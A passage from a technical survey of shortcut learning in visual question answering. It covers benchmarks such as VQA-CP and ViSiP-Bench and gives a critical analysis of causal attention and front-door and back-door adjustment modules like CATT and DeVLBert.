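Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed this advantage by dividing the same questions differently. Their dataset is called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and has one version for each version of VQA. They built VQA-CP v2 as follows:

1. They merged the training and validation questions of VQA v2. (The answers to its official test questions are not public.)
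2. They sorted the questions by their first few words, such as "What color is the" or "How many". There are 65 of these prefixes, according to Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *MUTANT*.
3. They grouped questions that had both the same prefix and the same correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog goes into another group.
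4. They assigned whole groups to training or test. At each step, one unassigned group went to the test part. Then the training part received the unassigned group that contained the most words still missing from it but present in the test part. Once the test part held about a third of the data, all remaining groups went to training.

The correct test answers for any prefix therefore never occur with that prefix in training. For example, the most frequent test answer to "What color" questions is "red", while "white" and "black" are common in training. Step 4 matches words between the two parts so that models can still learn what the test requires. The training part contains 99% of the content words in the test questions, and its 1,000 most frequent answers cover about 96% of the test answers. Both parts draw their photographs from the same collection, and many photographs appear in both with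 different questions.

The table compares models trained and tested on VQA v2 with the same models trained and tested on VQA-CP v2. The last two rows come from Gokhale and colleagues, and the others come from Agrawal and colleagues. SAN is another attention model, and LXMERT is a larger network pretrained on images and text.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each prefix | 32.06% | 8.76% |
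| Question-only network | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% |
| UpDn | 63.48% | 39.74% |
| LXMERT | 74.16% | 46.23% |

The first row would be zero on VQA-CP if the ten people who answered each question always agreed.

UpDn's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 42.3% on yes-or-no questions and from 42.1% to 11.9% on number questions, but only from 55.7% to 46.1% on the rest. The yes-or-no result is the strongest evidence of a shortcut, because random guessing would score about 50%. A model that couldn't interpret the images would do no worse than that, so something UpDn learned in training must have pushed it toward wrong answers.

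Shortcuts probably cause only some of the drop. If "red" never appears in training as an answer to "What color is the", the task is harder even for a network that uses the image. VQA-CP also tests only the link between prefix and answer, so later benchmarks such as VQA-CE and VQA-VS cover other shortcuts. Some methods have inflated their VQA-CP scores by exploiting the known reversal.

The design hardly applies to multimodal language models. It depends on controlling which combinations of question and answer appear in a model's training data, and the web data used for pretraining probably already contains most of them.

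### Edited images

An edited image can show how a model responds when only one detail changes. In *Yin and Yang* (2015), workers rearranged clip-art scenes so that the answer to a yes-or-no question flipped. This reduced the share of test items that had no counterpart with the opposite answer from 92.65% to 20.48%.

Photographs are harder to edit. Gokhale and colleagues used COCO's hand-drawn outlines to erase objects from photographs, then filled the holes with a generative network. They also inverted the colors of objects. They made these images for training, but the same edits can serve as a test. If a photograph shows three people and the editor removes one, the answer to "How many people are there?" should change to "two", while the answer to "Is there a person?" should stay "yes". The second question is a control, since a model that changes both answers may be reacting to the edit itself.

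This is a real risk. Hosseini and colleagues deleted the patches of COCO images that contained an object and asked whether the object was there. If the image contained something that often accompanies the object, Qwen2-VL wrongly answered "yes" 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% if it did not. On unedited photographs without the object, the corresponding rates were 13.5% and 1.8%. The misleading cue made a clear difference in both cases, but deleting patches raised the error rate even where there was no cue. (The model may also have inferred the object from the shape of the gap.)

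### Searching for unknown correlations

All of these tests require someone to suspect a particular shortcut. *SpurLens* looks for visual cues that nobody has named in advance. For a fire hydrant, it works like this:

1. GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear near fire hydrants, such as a road, and filters out unsuitable ones.
2. An object detector scores every photograph for each proposed cue.
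3. For each cue, the program picks the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest. In one run all of these contain a hydrant, and in another none do.
4. The model under test answers three differently worded versions of "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?"
5. The program reports the cue with the largest gap in "yes" answers between the two sets of photographs.

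The table shows the average results for COCO objects. A false detection is a "yes" for an object that isn't there.

| Model | Object recognized, with cue | Object recognized, without cue | False detection, with cue | False detection, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
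| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3.5 dates from 2026 and the others are older. All five are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may do better.

The recognition gaps probably overestimate the cue's effect. *SpurLens* keeps the largest of many measured gaps, which favors cues whose gaps are large by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found that chance alone doesn't explain them. A bigger concern is that the gap is an association in the sense of the first section. Photographs of hydrants without a road may also show the hydrant smaller or from an odd angle, which could make it harder to recognize. Isolating the road's effect would require adding or removing the road while leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

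*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for unexpected associations without needing questions that have correct answers. It tests models such as CLIP that rank images by how well they match a text. One model writes captions for all the images in a set, another extracts the things mentioned, and the method then compares how often each thing appears among the top-ranked images with how often it appears in the whole set. For example, when AIMv2 ranked a collection of faces for the query "person", the share of Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher among the top results than in the whole collection. Parent and colleagues could check 15 associations on a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction there.

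Captions contain errors, but these need not ruin the comparison. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a caption mentions something that is in the image and $\beta$ the probability that it mentions something that is not. Then the expected measured difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (\alpha - \beta)\, \Delta_{\text{true}}$$

If captions mention a smile for 80% of smiling faces ($\alpha$) and 10% of others ($\beta$), a true 20-point difference in smiling between the top-ranked images and the rest appears as 14 points in the captions. The sign is right as long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. This assumes that the captioning model errs in the same way on both groups of images, which could fail if it shares a bias with the model under test.

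*SPELUNKA*'s findings suggest cues worth testing, because many multimodal language models use image encoders of the kind it studies. It doesn't test question answering, though, and an association in its ranking doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

### Current models on images that defy expectation

*MM-SpuBench* (2024) sorts misleading cues into nine types, including background, co-occurring objects and relative size. It has 2,400 multiple-choice questions about images that CLIP had misclassified. GPT-4V wrote the questions to mention the misleading cues. For an image of a boot on a bathroom sink, the wrong options include "a container for liquids".

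GPT-4V itself scored highest, at 80.9%, followed by GPT-4o with 78.0% and Claude 3 Opus with 77.2%. GPT-4o got 83.9% of the questions about co-occurring objects right but only 60.9% of those about relative size. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. The benchmark has no matching questions without the misleading cue, so some of the errors may be due to difficult images rather than the cue.

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark that deals with part of this problem. ViSiP-Bench has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are rare but possible, using both real photographs and generated images. Each model first answers without the image, which gives its blind answer $a_B$. It then answers with the image, which gives $a_V$. If $a^*$ is the correct answer, the *prior adherence rate* is

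$$\text{PAR} = P(a_V = a_B \mid a_B \neq a^*),$$

the share of questions on which the model sticks to its wrong blind answer once it has the image. The questions that it got right blind don't count. For GPT-5.5 there were only 39 of these.

| Model | Correct | Same wrong answer as without the image | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% | 3.4% |
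| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% | 3.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 63.0% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 42.9% | 51.5% | 5.6% |

When GPT-5.5 answered a four-option question incorrectly, it chose the same answer it had given without seeing the image about 86% of the time. A model that picked its wrong answers at random would do so a third of the time.

In Ma and colleagues' overall results, the largest model in each of the six open-model families had a lower rate of prior adherence than the smallest, and the rate fell at nearly every step in between. These results hardly support their conclusion that prior adherence does not improve with scale. The conclusion fits better for certain categories of question, in which they found no consistent advantage for larger models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate from 42.7% to 47.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B, the only model they tested this way.

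A caption or a retrieved document can reinforce a model's prior. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tests this with 499 images of scenes that defy common sense and 499 ordinary ones. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and several texts for each image. For each unusual image, one of the texts is false and supports the answer that common sense suggests.

With only the unusual image and the question, six models scored between 8.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 56.3% (Gemini 2.5). Adding the false text lowered GPT-5.1's score from 26.3% to 7.9%, even though the prompt included an instruction to prioritize the image. The other five models scored higher with the false text, perhaps because the prompt without it lacked this instruction.

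These numbers are not very reliable. GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% on 100 of the unusual images after GPT-4o rewrote their false texts. It also scored only 64.0% on the ordinary images with no text, so some of its errors on the unusual images must come from something other than a conflict with common sense, such as unclear questions or mistakes by the grading model.

### Failure to perceive or reliance on a prior

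If a model answers "yellow" for a photograph of green bananas, it may have detected the green but the prior overrode it, or it may have failed to detect the color and fallen back on a reasonable guess. A high prior adherence rate is compatible with both. Causal remedies that weaken the prior could fix the error when the model has detected the green, but would do little when it hasn't, since it would still be unable to detect the color.

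One way to tell a shortcut from a failure of perception is to check whether the same model can extract the information under other conditions. Lai and Huang had GPT-5.1 describe the image before it saw the false text, and then compare its description with the text in a second step. Its accuracy rose from 7.9% to 84.2%. When the false text was present in both steps, accuracy was 63.7%. The model could therefore get the relevant detail from the image in most cases, so most of its original errors were not failures of perception.

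*Lost in Perception* (2026) gave models verified descriptions of the diagrams in physics and geometry problems. The models then solved a substantial fraction of the problems they had failed before, which points to perception as the cause of those failures. The rest seem to need better reasoning. The test is less clear when a model has a strong prior, such as that bananas are yellow, because telling it that the bananas are green might overcome the prior as well as make up for poor vision.

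Many errors of current models on simple visual questions seem to be perceptual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The benchmark measures reliability and wasn't designed to detect shortcuts, although a shortcut that works for one variant and fails for another would lower the consistency score.

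Two other recent benchmarks support the same conclusion. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions that are easy for people and finds consistent weaknesses in current models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgments about scenes, sorted 8,573 failures of 24 models by cause and attributed 53% to perception. But the share of perceptual errors depends heavily on the task. On *ChemExplain*, only 10 of GPT-5.4's 140 errors were perceptual, and 100 occurred in the last step, where the model had to attribute a property to the right cause.

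The two kinds of error can also overlap, because a shortcut can form within the vision system. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognize objects from the output of the image encoder alone. The classifiers still did about 6 points better when the usual cue was present, a gap similar to that of the complete Qwen2-VL model on the same images. This may help explain why prompts did so little. The gap remained even when they named the strongest misleading cue in the prompt.

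## Causal attention by front-door adjustment

CATT, short for causal attention, is a module that takes the place of ordinary attention in a vision-language network. Yang and colleagues designed it to approximate the front-door formula, so that a network could correct for confounders that nobody has identified or labeled. Ordinary attention combines the regions of the current image. CATT adds a second attention step over a dictionary of features from the whole training set. (In language models, "causal attention" means something unrelated, a mask that hides later words.)

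Yang and colleagues doubted that more data would remove spurious correlations. They pointed out, for example, that "sport" occurs with "man" 213 times as often as with "screen" in LXMERT's pretraining data. When asked what sport a screen was showing, LXMERT attended to the right region before pretraining, but afterwards it attended to the wrong one and answered "dancing" instead of "bowling".

### The formula in two steps

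Suppose two teams build a dataset of 1,000 photographs, each showing a person with either a horse or a cow. For each photograph, the annotators see only an object detector's tag, "horse" or "cow", which is sometimes wrong, and they answer the question "Is the person riding?" One team collects mostly horse photographs and is also more likely than the other to answer "yes", whichever tag it sees. Nobody records which team handled which photograph.

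Let X be the animal in the photograph, Z the tag, Y the recorded answer and C the team. The causal graph is X → Z → Y together with X ← C → Y, and C is unobserved.

| | Tag "horse" | Tag "cow" | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | 450, of which 324 "yes" (72%) | 50, of which 26 "yes" (52%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Photograph of a cow | 50, of which 24 "yes" (48%) | 450, of which 126 "yes" (28%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |

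"Yes" is 40 percentage points more common for horse photographs, but part of that gap comes from the teams. The front-door formula isolates the effect of the animal by estimating the effects X → Z and Z → Y separately.

1. **From photograph to tag.** The only back-door path is X ← C → Y ← Z. Two arrows collide at Y, so the path is already blocked, and the observed rates are the causal ones: $P(z \mid do(x)) = P(z \mid x)$. A horse photograph gets the tag "horse" 90% of the time and a cow photograph 10% of the time.
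2. **From tag to answer.** Here the back-door path is Z ← X ← C → Y. It runs through X, so adjusting for X blocks it, although C remains unknown: $P(Y \mid do(z)) = \sum_{x'} P(Y \mid x', z)\, P(x')$. Half of the photographs show horses, so the tag "horse" leads to "yes" in 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 60% of cases. The tag "cow" does so in 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 40%.

The photograph affects the answer only through the tag, so the two results can simply be chained:

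$$P(Y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(z \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(Y \mid x', z)\, P(x')$$

This gives 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 58% for horse photographs and 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 42% for cow photographs. The animal accounts for 16 of the 40 points.

Because the numbers are invented, we can check the result against the hidden teams. Each team handled 500 photographs. The first team, with 400 horse photographs, answered "yes" to 80% of "horse" tags and 60% of "cow" tags. The second team, with 100 horse photographs, answered "yes" to 40% of "horse" tags and 20% of "cow" tags. If both teams had received only horse photographs, their rates of "yes" would have been 78% and 38%. The average is 58%, which matches the formula's result.

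A predictor that learned from the tags alone would find "yes" in 69.6% of cases tagged "horse" and 30.4% of those tagged "cow". It would overestimate the tag's real effect, which is the difference between 60% and 40%. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary attention leads to the same error. In their account, X is the image and question, Z is the regions that attention selects, and the classifier learns to predict the answer from Z without adjusting for X.

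### How two sums become two attention steps

In a network, a function $g$ turns a selected feature $z$ and an input $x'$ into answer scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Computing the formula exactly would mean running $g$ on every region of the current image paired with every training input. With 36 regions and 80,000 training images, that is almost three million runs for one question. CATT replaces them with a single run on two averages:

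$$P(Y \mid do(X)) \approx \text{softmax}\big(g(\hat{z}, \hat{x})\big), \qquad \hat{z} = \sum_z P(z \mid X)\, z, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{x'} P(x')\, x'$$

This shortcut, called the normalized weighted geometric mean, makes two approximations. It averages the scores before the softmax, whereas the formula averages the probabilities after it. It also replaces the average score over many inputs with the score of one average input, which is exact only if $g$ is linear in each input.

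The first approximation causes little error when the probabilities are moderate. For the 72% and 48% in the table, averaging before the softmax gives 60.6%, and the correct value is 60%. But if the two probabilities were 99% and 30%, it would give 87% instead of 64.5%. Networks are often this confident, so the error could be large in practice.

Ordinary attention computes the average $\hat{z}$ as a weighted sum of the current image's regions, a step Yang and colleagues call in-sample attention. To compute $\hat{x}$, they add cross-sample attention, which works the same way but takes its keys and values from the dictionary.

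The CATT paper explains the intended effect with captions of snowboarders, most of whom are men in the training data. A network can learn to produce "man" from the snowboard alone. If the person also appears with objects from other images, such as a bike or a mirror, the snowboard is no longer a reliable cue and the network has to use the person. CATT does something weaker than training on randomly recombined images, which this explanation would describe well. It leaves the snowboard in the image and adds one averaged vector.

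### Adding the module to a network

For UpDn, which Yang and colleagues call BUTD, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the object detector on all the training images and collect the region vectors.
2. Group the vectors into 1,000 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that puts similar vectors together and represents each cluster by its average. These averages are the initial dictionary.
3. Keep the existing attention module, with the question vector as its query, to compute $\hat{z}$.
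4. Add a second attention module with the same query and with the dictionary as keys and values, to compute $\hat{x}$.
5. Join the two outputs into one longer vector and pass it to the rest of the network.
6. Train everything with the usual loss on the correct answers. The dictionary entries also change during training.

In a transformer, which has many attention layers, the dictionary enters at the first layer, and the two outputs then pass through the later layers in parallel. In each layer, the two streams share trained parameters, which keeps their vectors comparable. Image regions and words have separate dictionaries of 500 entries each.

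### Results on VQA v2

The table shows accuracy on the test-standard part of VQA v2, with the gains for each question type on the right. "Transformer" is a smaller network without vision-language pretraining.

| Base model | Without CATT | With CATT | Gain, yes or no | Gain, number | Gain, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 65.67% | 67.26% | 1.60 | 4.75 | 1.25 |
| Transformer | 69.82% | 71.27% | 1.15 | 2.75 | 1.40 |
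| LXMERT | 72.18% | 73.04% | 0.43 | 2.85 | 0.66 |

The LXMERT baseline is Yang and colleagues' own rerun of the released code. Against the published score of 72.54%, the gain would be 0.50 points instead of 0.86. Pretraining with CATT also took longer, at 960 GPU hours compared with 816 for the rerun on the same type of GPU. With CATT, LXMERT improved from 59.94% to 61.17% on GQA, a set of questions that take several reasoning steps, and from 74.4% to 76.0% on NLVR2, which asks whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs.

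The largest gains are on number questions. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of better attention, because a network can't count objects it doesn't attend to. That is plausible, but better attention in general doesn't necessarily mean fewer spurious correlations, since a network can count badly without relying on one.

The captioning results are more direct evidence about bias. With CATT, the share of UpDn's captions that mention an object missing from the image fell from 13.5% to 10.7%. Accuracy on gender words rose from 77% to 85% for UpDn and from 82% to 92% for the transformer. Accuracy on actions and attributes such as color rose by 8 to 10 points. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so these figures can't show whether the improvement would hold if the correlations changed.

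Ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, give some idea of what matters. These scores are for VQA v2 validation questions:

| Version | Transformer | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| No CATT | 66.29% | 69.52% |
| Dictionary starts from random values | 66.56% | 69.81% |
| Separate parameters for the two attention steps | 66.94% | 70.05% |
| 100 entries | 67.02% | 70.12% |
| 200 entries | 67.21% | 70.29% |
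| 500 entries | 67.33% | 70.40% |

The transformer gained 0.27 points with a random start and 1.04 with K-means, although the two versions appear to have the same number of parameters. The added parameters alone therefore don't explain the whole gain. But K-means may help just by giving training a better starting point. Results for different dictionary sizes differ by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which could partly be chance variation between training runs.

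### Whether the module performs the adjustment

The formula weights each input $x'$ by $P(x')$, its share of the whole population, but CATT weights dictionary entries by how well they match the current query. In the horse and cow example, suppose similarity puts 80% of the weight on photographs of the same animal as the current one. The result is then 65% "yes" for horses and 35% for cows, a gap of 30 points. The correct gap is 16 points, and the unadjusted gap is 40. If all the weight went to photographs of the same animal, the result would be 70% and 30%, the same as with no adjustment.

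Yang and colleagues address this in their supplement. They point out that $\hat{x}$ would be the same fixed vector for every input if the weights were correct, and they describe the query partly as a way to increase the network's "representation power". They are right about the fixed vector, but this undermines the causal reading. A fixed vector carries no information about the question or the image, so a network that receives it can't do anything it couldn't do with $\hat{z}$ alone. Once the averages have moved inside the network, the module therefore raises accuracy only when it departs from the formula.

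The dictionary also leaves out cluster sizes, so a K-means center that stands for 50,000 regions enters it the same way as one that stands for 50. Its entries represent regions, whereas $x'$ in the formula is a whole input (an image with its question).

In UpDn, the question vector queries the dictionary, and the dictionary is the same for every image. The module therefore gives the classifier an extra input, $\hat{x}$, that depends only on the question and not on the current image. For "What color is the banana?", the best matches might be clusters of banana regions, most of them yellow. Cross-sample attention could then strengthen the language prior, a possibility Yang and colleagues did not test.

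CATT's training also differs from the formula, which requires estimating $P(Y \mid x', z)$ from labeled examples and then averaging the estimates. CATT instead fits its final output directly to the recorded answers. The output that minimizes this loss is the ordinary conditional probability $P(Y \mid X)$, which is 70% for horses and 30% for cows. A sufficiently flexible network will approach these values with or without a dictionary. Only the limits of its design could keep it at 58% and 42%, and nothing in CATT's design would produce those values in particular.

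### Whether attention can serve as the mediator

Front-door adjustment requires a valid mediator, even if the calculation is perfect. In the example, the annotators saw only the tag, so the photograph could affect their answers only through it. But the VQA v2 annotators saw the entire photograph. The regions a network later selects could not have influenced their answers, so those regions are not a mediator between the photograph and the human answer.

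If Y is instead the network's own prediction, it does depend on the selected regions, but there is no confounding left to remove, because a trained network computes its prediction from the input alone and no hidden variable affects it by a separate route. A more charitable interpretation is that Z stands for the image content that people also use, such as the horse itself. The selected regions would then approximate an unobserved mediator, and the result would depend on how good the approximation is.

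Information can also bypass the mediator inside the network. UpDn's question vector reaches the classifier separately, and a transformer layer adds its input back to its output. Relaxed versions of front-door adjustment don't help here. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a conditional version that permits back-door paths between input and mediator if observed variables block them, but still requires the mediator to intercept every directed path from the question to the answer.

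The confounder may also affect the mediator. When Yang and colleagues explain dataset bias, they draw an arrow from the confounder to the objects that the detector finds, because common knowledge determined which kinds of objects the detector can recognize. Attention selects from these objects, so the arrow creates a back-door path between X and Z, which violates the formula's second condition. The simpler graph in their derivation omits this arrow.

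Finally, the formula needs labeled examples of each selected feature combined with other inputs. In the horse and cow dataset, the detector's 100 errors supplied them. But a network computes its selected features from the input, and a particular region occurs in only one photograph, so no labeled example combines a hydrant from one picture with the rest of another. Similar hydrants do occur in many different scenes, so the network may generalize reasonably, but the estimate then depends on how the network extrapolates, which the causal argument doesn't cover.

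### A control for added capacity

CATT could still reduce reliance on shortcuts. Its dictionary of common visual features might help for reasons unrelated to the front-door formula, but only experiments can show whether it does.

VQA v2 is poorly suited to that purpose because its training and test questions have the same statistics. For new answers from the same two teams, predicting 70% and 30% is more accurate than predicting the causally correct 58% and 42%. Successful deconfounding could therefore easily lower an in-distribution score. For example, a remedy for gradient starvation lowered average accuracy on CelebA while doubling accuracy on the worst group. Yang and colleagues' supplement adds captioning scores from an online test server and more hand-picked examples, but it has no VQA test where the answer distribution changes between training and test, such as VQA-CP.

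A better experiment would compare CATT with at least three other versions of the same network:

- One has a second ordinary attention step over the *current* image, with as many trainable parameters as CATT. It measures the benefit of added capacity.
- One has a dictionary built from unrelated images, which would reveal whether the features have to come from the training set.
- One receives the fixed average vector that the formula prescribes.

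All four versions would need testing on both VQA v2 and VQA-CP. If CATT removes confounding, its advantage over the other versions should be larger on VQA-CP, where correlations in the training set do not hold in the test set. An equal advantage on both would suggest that CATT is a better network in general.

### Later modules and what their ablations reveal

Later papers use similar modules for other tasks, mostly with the same approximation. *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) combines features of the current video with features from other videos in one attention module. *Deconfounded Reasoning for Multimodal Fake News Detection via Causal Intervention* (2025) uses a global dictionary of visual features, as CATT does. *Cross-modal Causal Intervention for Alzheimer's Disease Prediction* (2025) replaces the sum over other patients with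 attention over the current patient's own features. *Bridge* (2026), on visual recognition in new domains, still reduces front-door adjustment to estimating an average for the mediator and another for the inputs.

*Causality is all you need* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) puts three blocks side by side in every layer: one for front-door adjustment, one for back-door adjustment and one that assumes no confounder. The network learns how much weight to give each, but which adjustment is valid depends on how the data were generated. A training loss can't determine that, since it is lowest for whichever mixture best predicts the recorded answers.

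Three studies include ablations that help separate the effect of the adjustment from other sources of improvement. *Knowledge Proxy Intervention for Deconfounded Video Question Answering* (Li, Niu and Zhang, 2023) presents a module whose mediator is a store of facts from ConceptNet and Atomic, two common-sense knowledge graphs. In one of the paper's videos, a kangaroo jumps into a bag in an office. The base model answered "cat", presumably because cats are more common indoors. With the module, it retrieved facts such as the link between pouches and kangaroos and answered correctly.

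The module raised accuracy by 1.4 to 5.3 points for three base models on five benchmarks, and by 0.5 to 1.9 points for three pretrained models. The table shows the results when Li and colleagues removed parts of the module. HGA and HQGA are two of the base models, and MSVD-QA and NExT-QA are two of the benchmarks.

| Version | HGA, MSVD-QA | HQGA, MSVD-QA | HGA, NExT-QA | HQGA, NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
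| Base model | 36.7% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| Complete module | 41.2% | 43.3% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| Without the average over other videos | 40.7% | 42.9% | 53.6% | 54.6% |
| Without the knowledge | 36.8% | 41.3% | 50.2% | 51.9% |

Without the knowledge, the module kept its averages over videos, questions and combined features but beat the base model by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the mediator matters most because it carries the front-door adjustment. A simpler explanation is that the knowledge gives the model relevant facts that help it answer the questions. Li and colleagues also concede that a store with all the knowledge needed to answer the questions is nearly impossible to build, so some information will bypass the mediator.

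*Structure causal models and LLMs integration in medical visual question answering* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one mediator for the image and one for the question, with a frozen LLaMA language model to produce the answers. The aim is to prevent errors such as locating fluid around the lung at the lower right because many training images show a similar-looking abnormality there. The method replaces the sum over other images and questions with the features of the current image and question. In the horse and cow example, this puts all the weight on the current kind of photograph, so this step no longer adjusts for anything.

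To test whether added parameters explain their results, Xu and colleagues also passed the mediators directly to the next stage, without the adjustment. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter model on two medical datasets.

| Version | VQA-RAD | SLAKE |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mediators nor adjustment | 78.5% | 81.2% |
| Mediators, adjustment bypassed | 79.8% | 87.4% |
| Mediators and adjustment | 82.0% | 90.2% |

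On SLAKE, 6.2 of the 9.0 points gained came before the adjustment was switched on, although Xu and colleagues attribute the gain almost entirely to causal inference. The remaining 2.8 points amount to about 30 of 1,061 test questions, and the corresponding 2.2 points on VQA-RAD to about 10 of 451. Bypassing the adjustment also removes the computation that performs it, so the comparison doesn't hold model capacity constant. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some confounding may remain and that they have no measure of how much they removed.

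*When Open-Vocabulary Visual Question Answering Meets Causal Adapter* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most informative comparison. An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into a pretrained model whose other parameters stay fixed. The paper's causal adapter sits between the encoder and the decoder of VL-T5 or VL-BART, two models that generate their answers as text. It has three transformer layers with CATT-style attention, including a K-means dictionary of image features, and the paper compares it with an adapter of three ordinary transformer layers.

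For the test, Zhang and colleagues rearranged VQA v2 so that answers that occurred fewer than 30 times never appeared in the training set. This left 386 unseen answers, with 9,594 test questions.

| Version | VL-T5, seen answers | VL-T5, unseen answers | VL-BART, seen answers | VL-BART, unseen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 60.37% | 28.29% | 59.38% | 26.85% |
| Ordinary adapter | 69.44% | 25.75% | 67.96% | 25.18% |
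| Causal adapter | 69.12% | 30.15% | 68.53% | 28.48% |
| Causal adapter and extra training losses | 69.40% | 32.69% | 68.79% | 31.24% |

Both adapters improved accuracy on seen answers by about the same amount. On unseen answers, the ordinary adapter did worse than no adapter, while the causal one did better, with a lead of 4.4 points for VL-T5 and 3.3 for VL-BART. The extra capacity of an ordinary adapter therefore doesn't produce the same benefit. This comparison is nearly the control that CATT lacked, but the causal adapter still has the dictionary and an additional attention step.

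The result is good evidence that a dictionary of training features can help a model generalize to rare answers. It is weaker evidence of deconfounding, because the adapter has the same mismatch with the formula as CATT and the dictionary may simply limit how far fine-tuning overrides what the model learned in pretraining. The adapter did best with a dictionary of 100 entries, whereas CATT did best with 500, the largest size in its ablations. Generalizing to unseen answers also differs from resisting misleading correlations, since a model could learn to produce the rare answer "skeleton man" and still call every banana yellow. Running the same two adapters on VQA-CP would test more directly whether the dictionary reduces reliance on such correlations.

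## Adjusting for confounders estimated from the data

Back-door adjustment needs no mediator, so it avoids one of the main difficulties with CATT. But it needs a record of the confounder, which image datasets seldom contain. Several methods therefore build a stand-in from the training data, usually a dictionary of average object features or a division of the images into groups, and average over the entries or groups.

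### Object categories as confounders

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, applied this idea to the vectors that describe image regions. Their network, VC R-CNN, learns to name each object and to predict the class of one object from another in the same photograph. Ordinary training on the second task could teach it only which objects tend to appear together. For example, it might connect keyboards and mice with tables, where they mostly appear, instead of computers.

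VC R-CNN treats every object category as a possible confounder. In one of the paper's examples, X is a toilet, Y is a person and Z is a sink. To use invented numbers, suppose that 80% of photographs with a toilet also show a sink, compared with 10% of all photographs, and that a person appears in 10% of the toilet photographs with a sink and 40% of those without one. The observed rate of people in toilet photographs is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 16%, while the adjusted rate is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 37%.

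Wang and colleagues found a rise of this kind in COCO's labels and connected it with the common sense that people use toilets. This interpretation is doubtful because a sink is not a common cause of toilets and people, and the kind of room is a better candidate. They concede that many confounders are unobserved and treat objects as visible effects of these confounders, but adjusting for such effects generally removes only part of the confounding. They also consider both directions meaningful, from toilet to person and from person to toilet, but a causal graph of the kind Pearl's theorem assumes can't contain both arrows.

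The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the detector's vectors for all training regions in each category. For COCO this gives a dictionary of 80 entries $z_i$.
2. For a pair of regions with vectors $x$ and $y$, compare $y$ with every entry to get attention weights $a_i$.
3. Combine the entries, using both the attention weights and each category's overall frequency: $\hat{z} = \sum_i a_i P(z_i)\, z_i$.
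4. Predict the class of $y$ from $x$ and $\hat{z}$.

As in CATT, the average is inside the softmax. The method adds attention weights to the back-door formula, meant to select the confounders that matter for $y$. These weights also depend on the region whose class the network has to predict, so they could leak the answer. A separate filter estimates the direction of causation and discards training examples that probably involve a collider.

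The resulting region vectors can be added to those of an existing model. Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements in captioning, VQA and visual commonsense reasoning.

*DeVLBert* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to words. It builds on ViLBERT, a transformer that learns from about three million web images and their captions by filling in masked words and objects. In these data, a shirt appears in 5.98% of the cases where the caption contains "instrument". Adjustment lowers this to 3.10%. DeVLBert uses separate dictionaries for words and objects, but only in pretraining. The finished model has exactly ViLBERT's architecture, so added capacity can't explain a better score, though it might for CATT.

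### The audit of DeVLBert

*Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models* (Cornille, Laenen and Moens, 2022) examines whether these calculations amount to back-door adjustment, whether they explain the reported gains, and whether the attention weights identify confounders.

Suppose X is an umbrella and Y a puddle, with a rain cloud and a sprinkler as confounders. The back-door formula sums over four combinations: both present, only the cloud, only the sprinkler, and neither. VC R-CNN and DeVLBert have just one term for each object, for the case where it is present. Cornille and colleagues show that the two calculations agree, apart from scaling, under two extra assumptions:

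- The average of the vectors for the objects present, with zeros for the absent ones, identifies each combination uniquely.
- The confounders are independent of each other.

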